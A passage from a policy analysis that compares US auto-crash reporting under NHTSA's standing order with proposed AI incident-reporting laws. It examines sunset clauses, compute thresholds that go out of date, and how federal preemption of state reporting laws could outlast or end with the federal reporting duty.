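| Driver-assistance crash in which the only trigger is that a car needs towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of an automated car | Reportable if it caused any property damage | Reportable if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
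| One crash, two responsible companies | Both report | Usually one reports |
| A month with no crashes | Company files a report confirming this | No report |

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the agency for no longer requiring some reports and doing little about underreporting. The agency explained that it had learned from thousands of reports since 2021 which crashes were worth investigating, and that "fender benders" seldom were.

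This supports the argument that a regulator can improve a reporting duty by running it for a while. The agency had also used the crash reports in investigations involving six companies by the end of 2024. The administration wanted a single federal system to replace what NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. The compute reports had produced one confidential survey and no known investigation, so they had fewer defenders. These differences could explain why only the crash-reporting duty survived, though party politics may explain it just as well.

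Companies no longer have to file a report for months without crashes, which saves a little paperwork but removes a useful check. Under the 2023 version, every company had to file something each month, so the agency would notice if one stopped. Now a company with no crashes looks the same to the agency as one that has stopped reporting. An AI reporting law would have the same problem unless it made developers confirm regularly that nothing had happened.

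### Did the number of reports fall?

Driver-assistance crash reports seem to have risen, even though the narrower rules should have reduced them. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten and a half months, or roughly 450 a year. In May 2026 the agency expected 3,704 reports a year, about eight times the earlier rate, and said that was consistent with what it had received under the new rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, thought even 3,704 was too low.

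The most likely reason for the growth in reports is that many more cars now have driver assistance. Companies may also have become better at detecting crashes. Because of this growth, the totals don't show how many reports the narrower 2025 rules removed.

The agency expected about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, January 2026), an NHTSA talk, analyzed only 1,493 separate crashes, so the agency probably assumed that robotaxi fleets would grow quickly.

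Even full crash counts from before and after June 2025 would be hard to compare. NHTSA publishes the earlier and later reports in separate files, and its charts, which used to sort crashes by the type of system a car was equipped with, now sort them by the type that was in use. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so crash rates can't be calculated from the data.

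The agency estimated that the new rules would cut the time companies spend on reports by 39 percent, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

### Crashes the companies didn't know about

A company has to report a crash only after it receives "notice" of it from any source. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that this leaves a gap, because a company that collects less data from its cars will learn of fewer crashes.

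Its example was Ford, whose BlueCruise system was involved in two fatal crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. Ford had a program that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed it to transmit information about crashes.

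Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to require manufacturers to look for crashes whenever they have the technical ability. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and customer complaints. But this doesn't help when nobody tells the manufacturer that driver assistance was switched on.

California's AI incident deadline, which starts at discovery, has the same weakness. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous.

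### A second expiry date

The crash reports also depend on an approval that expires. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before collecting information from the public, and nobody has to respond to a request that lacks a valid control number from that office. NHTSA (2021) began with a six-month emergency approval. In March 2023 the budget office approved the collection for three more years.

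On March 4, 2026, two days before those three years were up, NHTSA published a notice asking to extend a "currently approved" collection. By late May, it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one. The new wording suggests that the approval had expired in between, even though the order itself runs until April 2028. If so, a company that didn't report that spring might have had a legal excuse.

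There is no sign that companies took advantage of the gap in approval. The agency's public data files run through May 15, 2026, and most of the 14 comments on the March notice supported a three-year extension. But the companies may not have noticed the gap, and they had good reason to expect the approval back soon. A federal AI reporting rule could face the same problem, since the Paperwork Reduction Act generally covers requirements imposed on ten or more people or companies.

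NHTSA has long planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman expected a proposal that November in *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note written while the order was still due to expire in April 2026. The plan was still on the Transportation Department's spring 2025 agenda, according to the law firm Sidley. In May 2026, the agency was still only planning the regulation.

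Reissuing a temporary order is quicker than writing a regulation, which may be why the order has lasted so long. Relying on temporary orders also makes the crash reports less secure than their history suggests. The agency has never let a term run out, so nobody knows whether companies would keep reporting after one did. Until the regulation exists, a future administration could also withdraw the order well before April 2028, much as Trump ended the compute reports.

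## Whether thresholds can stay current without an expiry date

NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times without waiting for it to expire. AI reporting rules are harder to keep current because most depend on a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, and the officials who receive the reports may have no power to change it. Supporters of a fixed term expect these thresholds to go out of date quickly and want the rules to expire with them, while those who favor a lasting duty would let somebody adjust the thresholds.

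A fixed threshold can become too broad or too narrow over time. As companies spend more on training, it covers a growing number of models that may not be especially dangerous. Better training methods can also let developers stay below it while building models as capable as those it once covered.

### More models above the threshold

When President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, no model on the market had crossed it, according to Maldonado's Center for Data Innovation commentary, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

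Kumar and Manning (2025) made a more detailed forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the computation used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Training operations | Models by April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
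|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

A law could cover fewer or more models than these figures count. The figures include models released only in countries such as China, which American and European rules may not reach. They also come from a database of notable models, so they probably miss some obscure ones.

This growth looks manageable for reporting alone. The median forecast implies about 135 new models above 10^25 between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or about three a month, and an office that receives compute reports could read that many short notices. Maldonado calls excessive coverage a "compliance tax", but that term describes audits and risk frameworks better than it describes a notice that a model exists.

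### The same capability for less computation

If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^26/*g*^*t* after *t* years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts *g* at about 3, based on research from 2024. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates from 3 to 60.

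| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

After three years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, so nobody can use them today to choose the right threshold for 2029. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as equal capability, since a small model can match a larger one on some tests and fall well short on others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that efficiency could improve faster if AI systems take over more of the research. In the extreme case described in *The Closing Window*, a compute threshold would be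 useless because a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Even on the slowest estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a threshold set to cover that capability would be 27 times too high by the end of a three-year term. An end date therefore seems a poor way to keep rules current. Lawmakers might fix the threshold at that point, but if they missed the deadline, the whole reporting duty would lapse along with the outdated threshold.

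### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Whether a threshold can stay current without an expiry date depends on what it is for. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the computation used to train a typical model has grown four to five times a year over the past decade. To keep its position relative to the largest models, a threshold would have to rise at about the same rate, from 10^26 to between 6.4 × 10^27 and 1.25 × 10^28 in three years. To keep covering models of a fixed capability, it would have to fall over the same period to 3.7 × 10^24 or lower, which is at least 1,700 times smaller than the threshold that tracks the largest models.

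A rising threshold makes sense if officials mainly want to know about models with abilities nobody has seen before. A falling threshold makes more sense if they worry about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when more companies can build models that have it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are meant to address both concerns, since they define catastrophic risk by the harm a model could cause but apply only to "frontier" models.

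A European Commission spokesman described both failures in comments published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said that large numbers of models had probably exceeded the EU threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation.

### What counts toward the total

Changes in how developers build models have also made the total computation harder to calculate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning, but their definitions don't specify whether that includes the computation used to generate the attempts.

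Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, including 3 × 10^25 to generate attempts. (These numbers are invented.) The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts and 8 × 10^25 if the attempts don't. Counting everything is probably the more natural reading, but the developer has an obvious reason to leave the attempts out.

A developer can also start from somebody else's model. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under draft EU guidance that Pinsent Masons summarized, a company that modifies a model would take on the duties for systemic-risk models only if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1 percent is 10^24, well below that threshold.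 Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small model trained on a large model's answers can inherit much of its ability. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 removed that coverage and adopted California's definition.

None of the laws counts the computation used to run a model after training, known as inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing thresholds, found none that attached an obligation to it. More inference often improves a model's results, because the model can reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best one. A developer could therefore spend heavily on running a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and perhaps get better results than a rival with a larger model, without having to report anything.

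*Beyond Training* still considers training thresholds a useful first screen. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

### Who can change the number?

| Law or bill | Who can raise the threshold | Who can lower it | Review |
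|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | Legislature | Yearly recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Under Secretary of Commerce, or Congress | Congress | At least every two years |

The Commission has the widest power. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk without changing the threshold, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

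Unlike the reporting duties, the Commission's power to amend the threshold has a fixed term. The term is five years from August 1, 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the official text as amended in 2026. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the term ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the EU's legislators object.

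But by April 2026, after holding this power for 20 months, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. France had asked for an urgent review before the duties began in August 2025, and Germany joined it in pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on local companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex. An internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

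The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider in its yearly recommendations to the legislature. The definition should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify who is covered, and developers should be able to tell early whether they are covered, if possible before training. These requirements favor a compute threshold over a test of capability, even if capability is what matters. The department must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the state law, so a change to the federal definition could change California's.

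Maldonado describes California's yearly review but mentions no equivalent in New York. The states now use the same definition, but the two could diverge if only California updates its version.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary contradictory instructions. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best covers dangerous models and leaves out the rest, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a threshold, but the Under Secretary may only "increase" it, and the review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

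If the threshold covers too many harmless models, the Under Secretary could raise it, and small developers would no longer have to report. But only Congress could lower it to cover dangerous models that appear below it.

The official could also fix one problem and worsen the other. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations in 2029 because training runs of 10^26 have become ordinary. If efficiency has improved threefold each year, a 2029 model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would be as capable as a 2026 model trained with 2.4 × 10^28. The new threshold would exclude it, although it would be far more capable than a 2026 model just above the original threshold. The bill's criteria should keep the model covered if it is dangerous, but someone would have to show that it is dangerous.

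One reason to want such a limited power is that no official could extend the duty to new companies without a vote in Congress. This matters because incident reporting under the bill has no minimum revenue. A start-up planning a training run below 10^26 would know that only a new law could bring it under the duty. A narrow power may also be easier to defend in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies interpret their authority broadly. But it also points out that Congress can largely avoid this problem by explicitly authorizing updates. Congress could explicitly authorize reductions in the same way, as easily as increases.

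The main argument against the limit is that setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low. A low threshold means some harmless developers have to be ready to file reports, while a high one means the government may not hear about a stolen model or a loss of control. The limit also favors people who want less reporting, since they need to persuade only one official, while those who want more need an act of Congress. Coverage could therefore shrink without a vote but not grow, a little like a gradual sunset clause. For a duty that only requires reports, these objections seem stronger than the case for the limit.

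Allowing officials to raise or lower the threshold might make less difference than supporters hope, because most of the pressure may be to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by operations per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the Clinton administration had to keep revising the figure to protect American computer makers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

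Changing a threshold can also be slow. The FRONTIER Act requires public notice and comment, which can take from several months to several years, and then a wait of at least 180 days. If a review came two years after the law passed and the rulemaking took another year, the new threshold would apply three and a half years after passage. With fourfold growth each year, the largest training runs would by then be 128 times as large.

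### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Lawmakers can avoid some of this delay by writing the adjustment into the definition. California legislators tried two ways of doing this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. In effect, its compute threshold would have fallen as methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The amount of computing needed to meet that requirement would have risen as computing got cheaper.

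Kumar and Manning considered a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, they expected it to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no steady rise. That would keep the office's workload stable. But officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold just because another developer had trained a much larger one.

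Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers instead of particular models, partly because the criteria for models may be hard to update. This would suit an industry with a few large developers, since a company would stay covered when it switched to smaller models or relied more on inference. It wouldn't cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

### Do incident duties go out of date in the same way?

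The argument that rules need an end date because their numerical thresholds become outdated is weaker for incident reports than for compute reports. An incident definition can describe events instead of setting a number. The theft of a model's weights will be as recognizable in 2030 as it is now, however much computation went into training the model. Covering too many developers also matters less, since those without incidents file nothing.

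The concern still has some force, because the FRONTIER Act counts an event only if it involves a model above the compute threshold. A developer would not have to report the theft of the weights of an equally capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, even if it had to report incidents involving its larger models. So the list of events may stay current while fewer and fewer dangerous events have to be reported.

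Lawmakers could fix this by dropping the compute test for incidents and keeping it for compute reports. The EU's incident duty for high-risk systems already has no compute test. Removing the test from the incident duty for the most powerful models would extend that duty to many more companies, some of which might not know they were covered. Limiting it to the most serious events, such as mass casualties, would reduce that problem, but officials would then receive fewer reports of thefts and near misses.

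Lists of events can also become outdated, though probably more slowly. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so the term might cover kinds of failure nobody has thought of yet, but developers and officials could disagree about whether it does. The Under Secretary could require more detail in each report by regulation, but the bill's section on rulemaking doesn't include the power to add a new kind of incident, so Congress would probably have to do that.

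## What a law can provide for the end of its term

A sunset clause can be a single sentence that gives an end date. If lawmakers write nothing more, the duty stops that day, even for a developer halfway through a report, and officials may not know whether they must still keep old reports secret. Lawmakers in other fields have written clauses that deal with most of these problems. In an American AI law, they also have to decide what happens to preemption, because a ban on state incident-reporting rules can outlast the federal duty meant to replace those rules.

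### Getting a decision before the date

A law can require a review while there is still time to act on it, as Britain's payment reporting rules do. The British ministry reviewed its own rules, but an AI law might assign the review to an outside body such as GAO. Under the FRONTIER Act text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, GAO would report every year on the market for independent AI auditors, but nobody outside the Commerce Department would assess whether the incident reports were useful. Lawmakers could require an outside assessment by adding a sentence to the bill. They should probably also make the department keep its data in a form GAO can read, since the agency that ran the chemical plant program did not.

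A law can also require a vote, which a review alone does not. Under the National Emergencies Act, if a member of Congress introduces a resolution to end a national emergency, the committee has 15 days to report it, and the chamber then has three days to vote. In March 2019 the Senate passed such a resolution on the southern border emergency by 59 to 41, but President Trump vetoed it. An ordinary bill with the same support could have failed in the Senate, because most bills need 60 votes there.

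Congress could give the renewal of an AI reporting duty the same treatment. Supporters would then need only 51 votes in the Senate, and a single senator could not hold up the bill as Rand Paul held up the chemical program. But each chamber controls its own rules. In March 2025 the House decided that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergencies behind new tariffs. So the 15 days never ran out, and the House avoided a vote that the act was supposed to guarantee.

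A law can also extend the duty for a short time if lawmakers miss the deadline. Under the General Education Provisions Act, many federal education programs continue for one extra year unless Congress has already passed a law to extend or end them. That provision mostly concerns funding, but the same wording would work for a reporting duty. An automatic extension of 120 days would have covered both lapses in the cyber threat-sharing law and every late renewal of the mortgage disclosure act. It would only have postponed the end of the chemical program, which Congress still hasn't restored.

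The drawback is that Congress may treat the later date as the real deadline. The Higher Education Act got its automatic one-year extension in 2014, and Congress didn't pass a full renewal during that year either.

### Reports and records that outlast the duty

Suppose a federal law with a 15-day reporting deadline expires on December 20, and a developer discovers on December 10 that somebody has stolen a model's weights. Its report is due on December 25, five days after the law expires. A general federal statute preserves penalties after a temporary law expires, but only those a company has already incurred. The developer won't have missed its deadline by December 20, so the statute may not allow a penalty if it never reports the theft.

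A clause in the USA PATRIOT Act let investigators keep using its temporary surveillance powers after they expired, for foreign intelligence investigations that had begun before the expiry date and for offenses committed before it. An AI law could similarly require a report on any incident that a developer discovered before the law expired. It could also cover incidents that happened before then but were discovered later. Developers would then have to keep reporting old incidents after the law ended, so lawmakers might want to limit this duty to a year or so.

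A law also needs to say whether records must be kept after it expires. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers keep each full audit report for as long as they have a model in use, plus five years. If Congress added only an expiry date, the duty to keep those reports would presumably end along with the duty to produce them.

Companies care most about confidentiality. The cyber threat-sharing law continues to protect information that companies shared before it expires, and an AI law could copy that clause. The FRONTIER Act's protection for incident reports is weak even before any expiry, because it exempts licensed auditors' assessments from freedom of information requests but has no such exemption for incident reports. The Under Secretary of Commerce, who receives the reports, would have to limit access to people who need the information, and would otherwise have to rely on the general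 exemption for confidential business information. State attorneys general could also ask for copies, and state public records laws might then apply to them.

Congress can also restore a law retroactively, as it did for the cyber protections in February 2026. That was fairly easy because the protections only benefited companies. Restoring a duty is harder because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, and courts assume that a law applies only to the future unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Congress could more simply give developers 30 days after the renewal to report everything they discovered during the lapse, and penalize only those that miss the new deadline. This works only if developers still have their logs, which is another reason to let the record-keeping duty outlast the rest of the law.

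### Four ways preemption and reporting can part

Preemption can end before the federal reporting duty, after it, or at the same time. The table assumes that California, New York and Illinois still have their incident reporting laws.

| What happens | Reports to the federal government | Reports to the states |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and preemption expire together | None | Covered developers report to California, New York and Illinois |
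| Duty expires, preemption stays | None | None |
| Preemption expires, duty stays | Frontier developers report to the Commerce Department | Covered developers also report to the three states |
| A court strikes down the duty, preemption survives | None | None |

Developers with models on the European market would still have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office in all four cases.

Congress has deliberately kept preemption without a federal duty before. When it deregulated air fares in 1978, it also barred the states from regulating them, and that bar remained after the federal board that had set fares closed at the end of 1984. Congress wanted no fare regulation at any level. Someone who thinks incident reporting should be entirely voluntary might want the same for AI. But if a court strikes down the federal reporting duty, AI could end up with preemption and no federal duty without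 Congress choosing it.

When preemption expires but the federal reporting duty continues, a developer could still argue that the federal system implicitly preempts state law. The Washington Legal Foundation makes a similar argument about another bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. It thinks the bill would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state AI laws without an express preemption clause. The argument seems doubtful for incident reports. A developer can easily send one to both the federal government and California, and a sunset on preemption suggests that Congress expected states to regulate again.

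### What would have happened under the June draft

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives an end date only for preemption, but the Cato Institute and Roll Call found one for CAISI too. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's review, adds that section 111, which contains the incident reporting duty, and section 112 would also have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

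So the duty and the preemption would probably have expired together. Developers would have stopped reporting to CAISI, and the states could have resumed enforcing their own laws. The federal government would have lost its direct source of information, but California's Office of Emergency Services could have passed on what it received.

This arrangement is safer than it looks because neither level of government could have blocked the other from collecting reports while collecting none itself. Its weak point is the handover, since a developer that discovered an incident just before the expiry date might not have owed anyone a report unless Congress had kept the federal duty in force for incidents from before that date.

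### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill sets no end date for the federal duties in section 4 or for section 9, which preempts state law, so the danger is that a court or a later Congress removes the duties and leaves the preemption in place. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. As critics have pointed out, the bill's text does not make this bar depend on the federal duties being in force.

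A court could strike down some of the FRONTIER Act's reporting requirements on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content probably violated the companies' right to free speech. The Act's public reports on new models look more like that law than its confidential incident reports do, so incident reporting would probably be safer from a challenge. But if a court did strike it down, the states could not replace it.

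Critics have also complained that the bill lacks a severability clause, which sets out what happens to the rest of a law when courts strike down part of it. An ordinary severability clause keeps the rest in force, as courts usually do anyway, so adding one would make it more likely that preemption outlasts the federal duty. The bill instead needs a clause that ends preemption if the federal duty ends.

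The Occupational Safety and Health Act similarly lets states regulate any workplace safety issue for which no federal standard is in effect. Section 9 could likewise apply to state incident reporting only while developers have an enforceable federal duty to report. That condition would cover the duty's expiry, its repeal or a court ruling against it, as well as the first 180 days, before the Under Secretary must have a system for receiving reports.

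### The gaps that exist from the first day

Even with the federal duty in force, section 9 covers more than section 4 does. The federal duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. For the purposes of preemption, though, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Read literally, section 9 would stop California from making a company below the threshold report an incident, although that company would owe the federal government nothing. (The heading of the clause refers to "frontier" AI, so a court might read it more narrowly.)

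The preemption and the federal duty also cover different incidents. Section 9 stops states from requiring reports about a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which the sponsors dropped from the federal list in July. And because the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, more developers could fall outside the federal duty while the scope of the preemption stayed the same.

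*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) proposes "one-to-one preemption", which would avoid this. Congress would displace state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting in return for federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, was writing about the June draft, which he considered the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it preempted too much. The July bill comes much closer to his proposal, since its preemption covers those three subjects. But the preemption still differs from the federal duties in which companies and events it covers and how long it lasts.

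States would keep some ways of getting information. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that failed to file them. But the opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, and states would get no reports through it once the federal reporting duty ended. The bill also leaves states free to set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy. A state could probably require incident reports in its contracts, but this would apply only to developers that wanted to sell to it.

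### One national rule, or fifty?

One argument for a single national rule is that it would simplify reporting during an incident. Without preemption, a developer that had just lost its model weights might have to send separate reports to the Commerce Department, New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and another to California within 15 days. It would have to check the event against several definitions while its engineers were still investigating. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a press release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Supporters also argue that consistent national standards help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

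Only three states have incident reporting laws so far, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked all three. Filing a few similar forms is a minor cost for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The argument about a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if twenty states wrote their own definitions.

State lawmakers object that Congress keeps trying to take away their powers without doing the work itself. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported their fear that the June draft would stop them from dealing with AI's worst effects. The year before, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the draft would preempt the states and defer to federal frameworks "that do not yet exist", according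 to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The draft did contain a federal duty to report incidents, so his complaint is too strong on that point, though CAISI would have had to build the reporting system.

In Bullock's version of the objection, the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 matter more than the ones they already have, because the existing laws were only a foundation. States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress preempts state laws and then can't agree on an update to its own, the country could be left with a 2026 framework indefinitely. This seems the most persuasive argument against section 9 as introduced, because a permanent ban on state rules makes sense only if Congress can keep the federal ones current.

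Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Trahan's November proposal partly meets that standard, because it would override only state laws that protect the public less than federal law does. It might also allow state reporting duties to apply if the federal duty expired, since any state duty would then protect the public more than federal law. Whether it would do so depends on the bill's unpublished text.

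### Would the state laws come back by themselves?

If a federal law preempts a state's reporting law and then expires, the state law would probably take effect again, as long as the state hasn't repealed it. A preempted law normally stays on the books, but the state can't enforce it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's older insolvency law, which the federal bankruptcy act had suspended, took effect again after Congress repealed that act in 1878, without the state having to pass it a second time. California's SB 53 should also take effect again, since by its own terms it gives way only where federal law preempts it.

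Laws that a state passes during the preemption period are less secure than those it passed before. The June draft would have barred states from establishing a law on AI development, continuing one in effect or enforcing one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act bars them from adopting or enforcing one. A court might decide that a law passed in 2028 was invalid from the start, and the state would then have to pass it again after the preemption ended. In that case, states would get back their 2025 and 2026 laws without any of the updates that California's yearly reviews had recommended since. Congress could avoid this by letting states pass laws during the period, provided they take effect only when it ends.

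A revived law also needs staff and systems to carry it out. If preemption had lasted three years, California and New York might have reassigned the staff and closed the systems that received reports. The revived duties would probably not apply to incidents that developers had discovered while the states could not require reports.

California can avoid duplicate reports without preemption, because SB 53 lets developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard for as long as that standard lasts. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty might well qualify, since its deadline is shorter than California's and its list of incidents is mostly broader. It is unclear whether New York's law has a similar provision. If it doesn't, a developer there could have to file two nearly identical reports.

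### What each side could accept

Supporters of a fixed term should be able to accept an outside review, a guaranteed vote, and clauses that keep old reports due and confidential after the term ends. Automatic continuation is harder for them to accept, because the threat of expiry is supposed to make Congress act. They could accept a single extension of a few months that Congress can't repeat without passing a law.

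People who want no end date could accept the review and the guaranteed vote if the reporting duty continues unless Congress votes to end it. The duty would then get regular scrutiny without the risk of a lapse. If they had to accept an end date to get a bill passed, they would have good reason to insist on automatic continuation and on preemption that ends when the duty does, so that state laws could apply again.

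For supporters of voluntary sharing, the most valuable clause is one that keeps confidentiality protections in force after the duty to report expires. They could even accept a temporary duty if the government kept the reporting system open afterward, with those protections for companies that used it. Reporting would then become voluntary, much as it did for American hospitals in May 2024.

Whether preemption of state reporting laws should end with the federal duty is harder to settle. If it does, compulsory state reporting returns just when supporters of voluntary sharing had hoped compulsory reporting would end. If preemption continues, supporters of a compulsory duty lose it at both the federal and state levels. California's equivalence clause offers a partial solution, because the state can approve a federal guidance document as well as a law. A developer could then satisfy California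 by following voluntary federal guidance, provided the guidance is as strict as the state's requirements.
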